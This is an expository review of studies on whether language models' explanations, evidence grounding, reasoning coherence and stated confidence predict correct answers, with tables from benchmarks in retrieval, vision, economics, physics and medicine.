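Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested whether grounded explanations tend to come with correct answers. They gave language models a text, a question, and worked examples with explanations. One dataset consisted of invented puzzles, with statements such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", followed by a question such as "Who hangs out with a student?" Another dataset had questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with misleading paragraphs mixed in. Each test set had 250 questions.

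They called an explanation "factual" if it agreed with the text supplied, so they were measuring grounding. A program checked the puzzle explanations, and Ye and Durrett judged the others by hand. Their percentages for InstructGPT, the main model in the study, imply these results:

| Questions | Explanation written | Right if grounded | Right if not grounded | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | After the answer | 93% | 14% | 0.90 |
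| Puzzles | Before the answer | 67% | 35% | 0.63 |
| Wikipedia | After the answer | 73% | 12% | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia | Before the answer | 76% | 6% | 0.74 |

When the model explained before answering the Wikipedia questions, ungrounded explanations strongly predicted wrong answers, with 48 of 51 accompanying one. Grounded explanations predicted correct answers less reliably, since 47 of 199 came with wrong answers.

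The AUROC of 0.90 is due in large part to the design of the puzzles. If an explanation uses only facts from the puzzle and leads to the stated answer, that answer is almost certainly right. When the model answered first, 95% of its explanations led to its answer, so it could rarely justify a wrong answer without inventing a fact. When it explained first, only 65% did. Grounding was less informative in that case because the model could copy true facts from the puzzle and still give an answer that didn't follow from them.

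Ye and Durrett replaced the manual check with a measure of word overlap. They scored each sentence of an explanation by its highest overlap with any single paragraph, and the whole explanation by its lowest sentence score. They then combined this score with the model's own probability to choose which Wikipedia questions the model should answer. This raised average accuracy, taken over every possible share of questions answered, from 64.4% to 68.8%.

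They still considered overlap a weak signal. For example, one question asked how many chapters a manga series had. The paragraph about the series mentioned 24 volumes, and a misleading paragraph gave 64 for a different title. InstructGPT wrote that the series had 64 chapters, combining the name from one paragraph with the number from the other. An overlap score that pooled all the paragraphs would have counted both the name and the number as matches.

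### Grounded but wrong, and right but ungrounded

More recent studies have looked at retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and pass what they find to a language model. Papers on these systems often use "faithfulness" to mean grounding, not whether an explanation reports how the model reached its answer.

The largest comparison is by Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each answered 1,680 questions about the simulated records of a retail business. A model grader that couldn't see the correct answers checked whether the evidence retrieved for each answer supported every claim in it.

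| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the retrieved evidence | 42.0% | 24.7% |
| Not supported | 0.9% | 32.4% |

Supported answers were right 63% of the time and unsupported ones 3%. The resulting AUROC is 0.77, close to InstructGPT's figures on the Wikipedia questions, although the models are four years newer and the task is quite different. As in the earlier study, lack of support predicted a wrong answer much more reliably than support predicted a right one.

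Most of the supported but wrong answers probably came from retrieving the wrong evidence. When Choi and colleagues supplied the right evidence for every step, accuracy rose to between 97% and 99%. One of their questions requires finding the average product rating of the seller who presented a certain brand of canned vegetables. A system that identifies the wrong seller can look up that seller's rating and report it accurately, giving a wrong answer that matches the evidence it retrieved.

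The rate is much lower in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), which tested four systems that store long conversations and answer questions about them. Between 62% and 82% of their answers were fully grounded, and subtracting those that were correct leaves 4.5% to 8.7% that were fully grounded but wrong. One likely reason is that the grader, Claude Opus 4.5, checked all four systems against the same source evidence, whereas Choi and colleagues checked each answer against whatever the system had found, which might be about the wrong seller.

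Right but ungrounded answers can be far more common when the questions are about public facts. The AI company Oumi ran questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, through Google Search and examined the AI Overviews, the summaries above the results. With Gemini 3, about 91% of the summaries contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the sources they cited. About 52% were right without full support, compared with 0.9% in the retail study. Only 9% were wrong, so at most 9% could have been grounded but wrong.

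A model can reproduce public facts from its training data, which can't include the records of a simulated business. Oumi also used a strict standard, failing an overview for one unsupported sentence even if that sentence was irrelevant to the question. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported. Oumi checked the claims only against the passages that Google's links highlighted, and Gemini may have used other text.

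Google's AI Overviews became more accurate but harder to check after the move from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy was 85% with Gemini 2, and the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the linked sources rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. Google objected that the benchmark, SimpleQA, contains errors and doesn't represent ordinary searches. Oumi used its own unreleased model to judge whether the sources supported the answers, though it checked a small sample by hand.

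### False, incomplete and irrelevant evidence

Grounding shows that an answer fits the evidence, but not that the evidence is true. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible errors, such as a different date or place. They then measured how well they could use several scores to identify wrong answers and discard them, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect.

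For a small Llama model, an entailment score reached 0.21 with the original passages and −0.03 with the altered ones. An answer that accurately repeats a false passage gets a high entailment score but is wrong. The probability that the model assigned to the same answer without any passages reached 0.41 on the altered set, so this probability can be a useful check on answers based on passages.

Even with the original passages, entailment was a fairly weak predictor. Fadeeva and colleagues compared it with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. Semantic entropy was the better predictor for three of the four models, including the small Llama model, where it reached 0.53.

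Evidence can also be true but incomplete. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a system that was asked about a company's fundraising and retrieved information about the right year but nothing about fundraising. The model answered that the company had raised no money, which the documents didn't support. A strict entailment check should catch this error, but not an answer that accurately quotes an old mandate when a newer one is in another folder.

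Sánchez found that large document collections are still a problem for leading models of 2026. The six models he tested scored between 83% and 89% when given only the documents needed for the answer, and between 68% and 81% when they had to search the full collection. These scores come from the original grader, which marked some right answers as wrong. Sánchez recommends a "receipt" for every claim, meaning a link to the exact evidence behind it. Someone can check that evidence before approving the answer, but a receipt doesn't show what the search missed.

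Relevance is a separate problem. An explanation can describe its evidence perfectly and still mention nothing that favours its answer over the alternatives.

### Explanations of images

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) introduces one score for an explanation's accuracy and another for its relevance. It focuses on people who can't see the image an AI model is describing, such as blind users. In one example, a model has to say whether a photo shows morning, noon, afternoon or dawn. It answers noon, and explains that the shadows suggest the sun is at its peak and that a clock on a building indicates the time. The right answer is afternoon. The shadows don't show that the sun is at its peak, and the explanation omits the time on the clock.

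Visual fidelity measures how accurately an explanation describes the image. GPT-4o turns each visual detail in the explanation into a yes-or-no question, then looks at the image and answers it:

visual fidelity = questions answered "yes" ÷ all questions.

The explanation for noon scored 0.50.

Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out the other answers. The method has three steps:

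1. GPT-4o hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation.
2. It turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "The photo reflects noon".
3. An entailment model estimates the probability that the explanation supports each statement.

The score is then

contrastiveness = probability for the chosen answer ÷ sum of the probabilities for all answers.

In the example, the probability was 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and almost zero for the other two. The score was about 0.57 because the explanation fitted afternoon nearly as well as noon.

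He and colleagues tested both scores on 500 questions from each of three datasets. A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions that need everyday knowledge, VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about their own photos, and MMMU-Pro has difficult questions from many academic subjects. The models were LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o. The table shows how much higher the average score was for right answers than for wrong ones, averaged over the three models. The last row shows an older measure of whether an explanation supports the stated answer.

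| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 |
| Product of the two | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 |
| Support for the stated answer | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 |

The product did best on two of the three datasets. Visual fidelity alone was hardly better overall than the older measure, but it was more consistent than contrastiveness. Its difference was statistically significant in seven of the nine model-dataset combinations, versus five for contrastiveness.

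Neither score works well as a probability that the answer is correct. The average expected calibration error was 0.28 for visual fidelity and 0.25 for contrastiveness. On MMMU-Pro, the error for visual fidelity was 0.50, probably because the models often described a diagram accurately but then got the question wrong.

The poor results on VizWiz are partly due to its labels. GPT-4o answered "downtown Toronto" for a photo of the city, which counted as wrong because people had written answers such as "tall buildings". An expert examined 20 of GPT-4o's supposedly wrong answers with visual fidelity above 0.9 and found that 12 were valid. Contrastiveness had another difficulty, because VizWiz questions have no fixed choices and GPT-4o had to invent the alternatives.

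GPT-4o could also see the images whose explanations it was checking, so the score may depend on a strong checker. He and colleagues repeated the test on A-OKVQA and VizWiz with two smaller models as checkers. The average difference was 0.11 with GPT-4o, 0.06 with Gemma-3n-E4B and 0.15 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so visual fidelity can be measured without GPT-4o, but the choice of checker affects the size of the difference.

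### Showing the scores to people

He and colleagues then tested whether the scores help people decide which answers to believe. They used 100 A-OKVQA questions, half of which LLaVA had answered correctly. Participants saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the image, and said whether the answer was right, wrong or impossible to judge. Thirty participants saw each version of the display, and each person judged ten answers. Participants earned ten cents for a correct judgement and lost ten cents for a mistake.

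| Shown with the explanation | Correct judgements | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random number | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Product of the two | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

The first column leaves out "unsure" responses. Showing the product raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut over-reliance by 15.4 points compared with the explanation alone. The 95% interval for the gain in accuracy would be about 3 to 19 points if all the judgements were independent, but it is probably a little wider because each person made ten judgements.

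Showing people a random number cut over-reliance by 10 points, apparently by making them more cautious. They also rejected more right answers and said "unsure" more often, and their accuracy barely changed. So up to two thirds of the fall in over-reliance seen with the product could come from showing any number at all. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the product was informative, since accuracy was 10.3 points higher with the product than with the random number.

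Showing participants a description of the evidence worked about as well as showing them the product. When they saw which visual details the checker had confirmed and which it had not, 68.6% of their judgements were correct and they accepted 45.3% of the wrong answers. The visual fidelity number alone helped much less, perhaps because participants couldn't tell from a low number whether the unconfirmed detail mattered to the answer.

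Some of the study's conditions favoured the scores. Half of the answers shown were wrong, compared with 30% of LLaVA's answers on the full set of 500, and participants had a financial incentive to be careful. He and colleagues also did not specifically recruit blind users. People may respond differently when checking evidence takes extra work. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, 26 researchers trusted a model less when they could see which claims lacked support, but they relied on its text just as much.

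## Coherence

Coherence involves three separate tests: each step should follow from earlier ones, no step should contradict another, and the stated answer should follow from the steps. The four invented explanations below all give the wrong answer to the boron question, carbon.

| Explanation | What a coherence check finds |
|---|---|
| Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the midpoint is 6, which is carbon. | A step doesn't follow |
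| Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9. Because fluorine is element 7, the midpoint is 6, which is carbon. | Two steps contradict each other |
| Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the midpoint is 7, which is nitrogen. The answer is carbon. | The answer doesn't follow |
| Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 7, so the midpoint is 6, which is carbon. | Nothing |

The last explanation is a valid argument from a false premise. It passes all three tests because they compare parts of the explanation only with one another, not with a periodic table. An agent that misread "fluorine" as "nitrogen" could also pass without stating anything false about chemistry, since boron is element 5, nitrogen is element 7, and carbon is midway between them.

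Studies define coherence differently. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) counts even a logically valid step as incoherent if the explanation skips something needed to follow it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace valid if its steps are correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion.

### Coherent wrong answers in an economics exam

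The economics exam in *Wrong and More Confident* is the largest test of how coherence changes when answers are wrong. Piyush Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Each problem had two versions, one with a red herring, a passage of typically 37 words that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. The models answered each version five times with a request for a complete explanation and five times without, producing 45,402 scored responses.

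Grok 4.3 marked them with the verified answer and a worked solution in front of it. A response counted as coherent if its final answer followed from the reasoning it showed, so the mark covers only one of the three tests. These are the averages when Akimitsu asked for an explanation:

| | Without red herring | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 0.622 | 0.491 |
| Reasoning correct | 0.579 | 0.459 |
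| Explanation given | 0.932 | 0.924 |
| Coherent | 0.859 | 0.846 |

Accuracy fell by 13 percentage points and correct reasoning by 12, but coherence fell by only 1.3, which could be due to chance. For example, a problem about a bakery's prices might mention a tax that the town considered but never introduced. A model that mistakenly subtracts the tax can still do the algebra correctly and arrive at a price that follows from its working.

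Thirty-seven of the 38 models were less accurate with the red herring. Models that reason by default lost 11 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 14, but this difference between the groups could be due to chance. Models with no reasoning mode became more likely to repeat the same answer across the five attempts, while those that reason by default became slightly less likely to do so.

Akimitsu doesn't report coherence separately for right and wrong answers, but the averages set a limit. The coherence average covers every response in the condition, including those without an explanation, so it can be compared directly with accuracy. Even if every right answer was coherent, the remaining coherent responses must have been wrong:

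- without the red herring, at least 0.859 − 0.622 = 0.237, or about 24% of all responses
- with the red herring, at least 0.846 − 0.491 = 0.355, or about 36%.

At least 63% of the wrong answers were therefore coherent without the red herring, and at least 70% with it. So coherence could have separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at most 0.69 without the red herring and 0.65 with it, and would reach those values only if every right answer was coherent.

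Many of the responses that failed on coherence probably contained no explanation. Without the red herring, 14.1% of responses failed and 6.8% gave no explanation. If all the responses without an explanation were counted as failures, about 92% of the explanations that models did write were coherent. That is close to the rate for explanations that models volunteered without being asked, of which 93% were coherent but only 56% had correct reasoning.

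The grader knew the right answers, which may have affected its coherence marks. But if it had penalised wrong answers, the marks would have fallen along with accuracy, so this bias can't explain why they hardly changed.

Readers learn little from a coherence rating that almost every explanation receives. In the pilot study for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), human annotators gave physics solutions the same coherence rating in 92.2% of 103 judgements, and the researchers dropped the rating from the main study. Incoherence used to be more common, at least on some tasks, such as the puzzles that Ye and Durrett gave InstructGPT.

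### Choosing between two explanations

Coherence looks more useful in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal, Valentino and colleagues, 2024). Its method, IBE-Eval, is based on the philosophical idea that people should accept the hypothesis that best explains the facts. Each question described an event and offered two possible causes or effects. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models each wrote an explanation for each option as a series of "if… then…" steps, and IBE-Eval chose the option with the better explanation.

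The table shows how often each score picked the right option, across three models and two datasets. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Score | What it computes | Right option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether a logic program can use the steps to prove the conclusion | 51–55% |
| Parsimony (proof depth) | How many steps the proof needs | 53–67% |
| Parsimony (concept drift) | How many nouns the explanation adds to those in the question and answer | 57–67% |
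| Coherence | How strongly each "if" supports its "then", averaged over the steps | 56–66% |
| Uncertainty | How much the wording hedges | 56–70% |
| All of them combined | A regression on the five scores | 70–77% |

The consistency score was nearly useless for predicting the correct answer because the models could write a logically valid argument for either option. But arguments for the wrong option needed about 6% more steps and 10% more new concepts. Hedging was the best single predictor on average, though only slightly better than concept drift and coherence.

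Unlike consistency, the coherence score probably also reflects some factual knowledge. A logic program will apply the rule "if it rains, then the grass dries out" even though it is false. The coherence score comes from an entailment model, which should score that step low because rain doesn't dry grass. Dalal and colleagues found that low scores sometimes exposed factual errors, though averaging over the steps could hide a weak step.

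The test differs from a reader's usual situation. IBE-Eval always compared rival explanations for the same question, and the models wrote explanations for wrong answers on request instead of reaching those answers themselves. The questions were also easy for people, who chose the right option at least 90% of the time from the same pairs of explanations.

### Contradictions between several attempts

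A model's explanations can also contradict one another. Xu, Diao and colleagues built a benchmark called R2PE to test whether such conflicts reveal wrong answers (*Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, 2024). It has about 38,300 cases from eight datasets and six models of the GPT-3.5 generation, covering maths, physics, common sense and factual questions. In each case, a model answered a question five times, giving its reasoning each time, and its most common answer became the final one. About 47% of the final answers were wrong.

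The simplest warning sign is disagreement among the five answers, but all five can be wrong in the same way. One question asked for the nationality of an actor in the film *Hostage for a Day*. Four responses gave the same wrong answer, American, but disagreed about who the actor was.

To detect such conflicts, Xu and colleagues compared each response with every other one. For each sentence in one response, an entailment model found the sentence in the other that supported it best, and subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of support. The lowest result became the score for the pair, so a single unsupported sentence was enough to lower it. The full score was

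process score = (agreement between answers + average score for pairs) ÷ 2,

with agreement rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

Compared with counting matching answers, this raised the F1 score for detecting wrong answers by an average of 5.1 points out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged. F1 depends on the cut-off for flagging an answer, and part of the gain came from flagging more answers. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all cut-offs, improved by about 3 points.

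The reasoning therefore added some information to the answers, but it also produced false alarms. On one set of factual questions, the process score flagged 68 wrong answers and 53 right answers that agreement had accepted. In 14 of those 53 cases, the responses did contradict one another even though they agreed on the right answer. In another 7, they had reached it by different reasoning.

Comparing several attempts can expose a false premise that a single coherent explanation would hide, provided the model doesn't repeat it every time. If one attempt gives fluorine's atomic number as 7 and four give it as 9, the disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. The comparison would miss the error if all five gave 7.

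### Checking one step at a time

Other methods look for the step where a single chain of reasoning goes wrong. A grader that reads a whole chain at once can miss errors that carry over from earlier steps. Suppose a solution wrongly derives 5*x* = 9*x* − 20 and then concludes that *x* = 5. The conclusion follows from the equation, but it is unsupported because the equation is wrong.

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, designed a method called ARES to deal with this. It starts with the facts given in the question, which it normally assumes to be true, and works through the steps in order:

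1. An entailment model estimates the probability that the step follows from the claims accepted so far.
2. ARES accepts the step with that probability. If it rejects the step, later steps can't rely on it.
3. It repeats the whole process many times and averages each step's probabilities.

For example, suppose step 1 has a 90% chance of being accepted. If step 2 has a 95% chance of following when step 1 is available and a 10% chance when it isn't, its score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. For a chain of ten steps, 265 repetitions are enough to bring every score within 0.1 of its exact value with 90% probability. This guarantee covers only sampling error, so more repetitions won't correct the entailment model's errors about what follows from what.

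The table compares ARES with the best alternative on each dataset, using GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model. The figures are F1 scores averaged over sound and unsound steps.

| Dataset | ARES | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions (PRMBench) | 0.640 | 0.643 |
| Long reasoning traces (DeltaBench) | 0.708 | 0.699 |
| Recipes with something removed | 0.633 | 0.589 |
| Artificial logic chains | 0.903 | 0.628 |

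ARES did far better than simpler methods on the artificial chains, where You et al. had removed a rule so that every later step lost its support. It did about as well as those methods on reasoning that models had written more naturally.

Another test was whether ARES could choose between an original maths solution and a version with errors added. Using the average score over all steps, ARES was correct 73% of the time, compared with 79% for a method that checks each step against all earlier steps, including incorrect ones. Using only the final step's score, ARES was correct 66% of the time and no alternative exceeded 31%. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time, so the low figures may mean that ties counted as failures.

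What ARES can detect depends on its premises. If they include "fluorine is element 7", the argument for carbon passes. If they include only what the boron question states, a strict entailment model should also reject the correct claim "fluorine is element 9", because the question doesn't give atomic numbers.

### Valid reasoning and right answers

Step-by-step checks predict correctness less well when right answers come with invalid reasoning, which often happens on hard problems. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* cites a benchmark, ProcessBench, in which 51.8% of the right answers to olympiad-level maths problems had invalid reasoning.

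Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured this exactly in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using a program to check every step. They trained very small models only on valid solutions to artificial word problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems.

| Operations needed | Right answers out of 4,096 | Right answers with invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
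| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces accompanying right answers had no mistakes in form or arithmetic. The program found their errors only by comparing the traces with the problem. In one problem, the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of salivary glands in each manatee are both 21. A model that uses the first number where it needs the second still gets the right total. Someone checking only the solution's internal consistency would not find the error.

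In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on problems paired with solutions to different problems. It still answered 82% of the problems in the original range correctly, mostly the short ones, although none of its reasoning was valid. These models are tiny, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

Yeadon and colleagues studied much stronger models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions. Physicists and AI models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements.

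| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No false step | 130 | 0 |
| At least one false step | 24 | 83 |

Solutions with a false step were right 22% of the time, and those without one were always right. The second result is almost automatic, because a wrong final answer is itself a false statement. Solutions with right answers contained 24 errors. In 8 cases the model had corrected the error or abandoned that approach, and in 14 others the error concerned a side point or didn't change the result. The argument for the right answer failed in only 2 cases.

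This relationship is much stronger than the economics exam allows for coherence, but the physics labels cover more than coherence. A false claim about physics counted as an error even if everything after it followed logically. The human and model labelers also had access to the right answers.

Graders had more trouble finding errors without the correct answers. Fable 5 flagged 73% of the solutions with a false step and 4% of those without one, while Qwen3-32B flagged 68% and 62%, little better than chance. Even strong graders relied heavily on the answer they were given. When a solution's wrong answer was presented as verified, Fable 5 flagged only 19% of the wrong solutions, down from 83% when it saw no reference answer.

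### When coherence separates right from wrong

Evidence that coherence predicts a correct answer is compatible with evidence that it doesn't, because wrong answers have different causes. A careful coherence check can find an arithmetic slip or a skipped condition, since the steps no longer follow from each other, but an explanation that misreads the question or starts from a false premise can still be coherent.

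For a check that simply passes or fails each explanation,

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers that fail − share of right answers that fail) ÷ 2.

In the artificial logic chains used to test ARES, a missing rule broke every faulty chain, so a perfect check would reach an AUROC of 1. In the economics exam, at most 37% of wrong answers failed on coherence without the red herring and at most 30% with it. The red herring led to more wrong answers, but few of them were incoherent. Right answers with broken reasoning lower the AUROC further, as they would on the longest of Puduppully and colleagues' problems.

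In the quiz tournament, coherence ratings predicted correctness with 72% accuracy. Some wrong answers probably came from faulty reasoning and others from sound reasoning based on misleading information. A coherence check could catch the arithmetic mistake that led to the answer "carbon", but it might miss the error of an agent that reasoned well from a misleading planted clue.

A check can catch a misreading only if it compares the steps with the question as well as with one another. Even that comparison can miss an error caused by a red herring, because the irrelevant passage is part of the question and a step may quote it accurately. Akimitsu concludes that detecting such errors requires something outside the response, such as a verified answer, an independent solver or a changed version of the problem. The physics results suggest that a sufficiently capable reader can sometimes detect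 them too, by using knowledge of the subject, which goes beyond checking for coherence.

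## Stated confidence and hedging

Stated confidence and hedging could convey some of the information that a model may have about its answer but that its explanation leaves out, such as how close the model came to choosing a different answer. A coherence check can use only what the explanation contains.

### Ways of obtaining confidence

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a number, usually from 0 to 100, along with the answer. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt can ask for a probability for each option. Researchers can also read the probabilities that a model assigns to the options as it produces its answer, if the provider makes them available. Decision models such as Jev return these probabilities directly. Most users don't ask for any of these, so they have only the model's wording, such as "I think" or "definitely".

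In the puzzle task, asking GPT-4.1 for probabilities improved calibration but not the separation of correct from incorrect answers, and a simple correction had much the same effect. When Poelitz and colleagues flattened the model's original probabilities with a single correction factor, the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.16, while the AUROC went from 0.64 to 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance. Given some labelled answers, such a correction can fix inflated probabilities, but it can't add information they lack.

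The choice of scale also affects how well stated confidence predicts a correct answer. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to report confidence in several formats. On maths benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.74 with the words "low", "medium" and "high", 0.79 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with probabilities. With only three words, many right and wrong answers get the same rating. On general reasoning benchmarks, the AUROC also rose with the finer scales, from 0.64 to 0.69, but the ECE worsened from 0.24 to 0.33.

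An alternative that takes more computation is to have the model answer each question several times and measure how often the answers agree. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares this agreement with stated confidence on one set of tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85 and agreement among ten answers had 0.75. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 0.81 and 0.73. Agreement was slightly better only for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. On two other sets of tasks, the AUROC of the newer models' stated confidence was lower, between 0.66 and 0.75. Gemini 3.5 Flash separated right answers from wrong ones better than Claude on one of these sets, but Claude was much better calibrated on both.

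### Before or after the reasoning

A reasoning model can report its confidence before it starts working or after it has an answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that these are estimates of different things:

- before reasoning: P(correct | question)
- after reasoning: P(correct | question, reasoning, answer).

Suppose a model gets the boron question right in 7 out of 10 attempts. Its ideal confidence before reasoning is 70% on every attempt, including the three it gets wrong. Confidence before reasoning can therefore separate easy questions from hard ones, but only confidence after reasoning could also separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

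Confidence stated before an attempt can also predict success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry before it tried. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.71. The model had itself chosen problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, which probably made the ones it would settle harder to tell from the rest.

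The later estimate may not be much better than the earlier one. After training, Finlay and colleagues' smaller model reported its confidence at both points. On question types it had not trained on, its confidence rose by an average of 5 points between the two estimates when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

### GPT-6 Sol on medical questions

*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) asked GPT-6 Sol for a probability for each answer option on three medical benchmarks. MetaMedQA has 1,373 examination questions, PubMedQA has 500 research questions to answer from an abstract, and DiagnosisArena has 915 difficult diagnostic cases. The model answered each set both with and without reasoning first.

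| Benchmark | Reasoning | Accuracy | Average probability | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | Yes | 82.7% | 97.3% | 0.146 | 0.801 |
| MetaMedQA | No | 80.7% | 95.1% | 0.145 | 0.818 |
| PubMedQA | Yes | 78.2% | 92.3% | 0.141 | 0.732 |
| PubMedQA | No | 76.6% | 90.6% | 0.140 | 0.786 |
| DiagnosisArena | Yes | 82.4% | 90.8% | 0.084 | 0.768 |
| DiagnosisArena | No | 79.2% | 88.9% | 0.097 | 0.728 |

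In every row, the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but were too high. Reasoning made the model slightly more accurate but had no consistent effect on that separation.

On MetaMedQA with reasoning, GPT-6 Sol gave 93% of its answers at least a 90% probability of being correct, and 86% of those were right. When it gave a probability between 80% and 90%, it was right only 41% of the time. Answers in that range were therefore more likely to be wrong than right, but a reader who doubted only those answers would still miss most of the errors, because 180 of the 237 wrong answers had a probability of 90% or more.

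GPT-6 Sol made about 148 of its 237 errors on the 162 MetaMedQA questions where the right option was "I don't know or cannot answer", including 100 about an organ that doesn't exist. It chose that option on 8.6% of them. On questions with an ordinary right answer, it was 94.6% accurate. Its overconfidence on this benchmark therefore comes largely from failing to recognise unanswerable questions, and it could be much smaller on an ordinary exam.

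Jev's probabilities on MetaMedQA were better calibrated (ECE 0.063) than GPT-6 Sol's and had a higher AUROC (0.845), but they didn't let a user accept more answers at the same accuracy. The half of each model's answers with the highest probabilities was 94% right. GPT-6 Sol matched Jev here because it was more accurate overall. Jev's better calibration made its probabilities easier to interpret, while a user of GPT-6 Sol would have to learn to set the cut-off for accepting answers well above 90%.

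### Guessing a writer's age

Stated confidence was a much worse predictor of correct answers in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026). Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand, and six models had to match each text to its writer. The table combines results from the four versions of the task in which the models stated their confidence in each match.

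| Model | Accuracy (approx.) | Average confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 68 | 7.0 | 0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 88 | 5.7 | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 62 | 12.6 | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 34% | 73 | 8.0 | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 85 | 7.6 | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 22% | 88 | 5.2 | 0.015 |

The correlations correspond to small differences in confidence. Fable 5's confidence was about 2.5 points higher when it was right, and Grok 4.5's was about 3.5 points higher when it was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but its confidence in a particular match did not predict whether that match was right.

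The task probably explains much of the contrast with the medical results. Lee used texts that run against stereotype, such as a formal, cautious one by a 17-year-old and one about hockey tickets by a 45-year-old. If a model's confidence rises when a text fits a stereotype, it will be most confident where the stereotype is misleading. The same tendency could produce a positive correlation on more typical texts. Each model also judged the same three texts many times, so a negative correlation may only mean that a model reported especially high confidence on one text it repeatedly got wrong. The usual significance tests treat those repeated judgements as independent, so even Fable 5's positive result (p = 0.03) is doubtful.

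Also, DeepSeek V4 nearly always reported a confidence close to 88, so there was little variation to correlate with correctness. This narrow range can't explain the negative correlations, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's range was almost as narrow.

The clearest pattern is that each model had its own usual level of stated confidence. The models' averages ranged from 62 to 88 and had little relation to accuracy. Fable 5, for example, was the most accurate model but among the least confident. A stated confidence of 88 is better evidence of which model gave the answer than of whether the answer was right.

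### Why one model's 90 is not another's 90

The same habits appear on more ordinary questions. Sánchez gave several models a quiz on reading charts, with 102 scored answers per model:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8 |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally accurate, but their confidence differed by almost nine points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was as confident as GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 13-point difference in accuracy.

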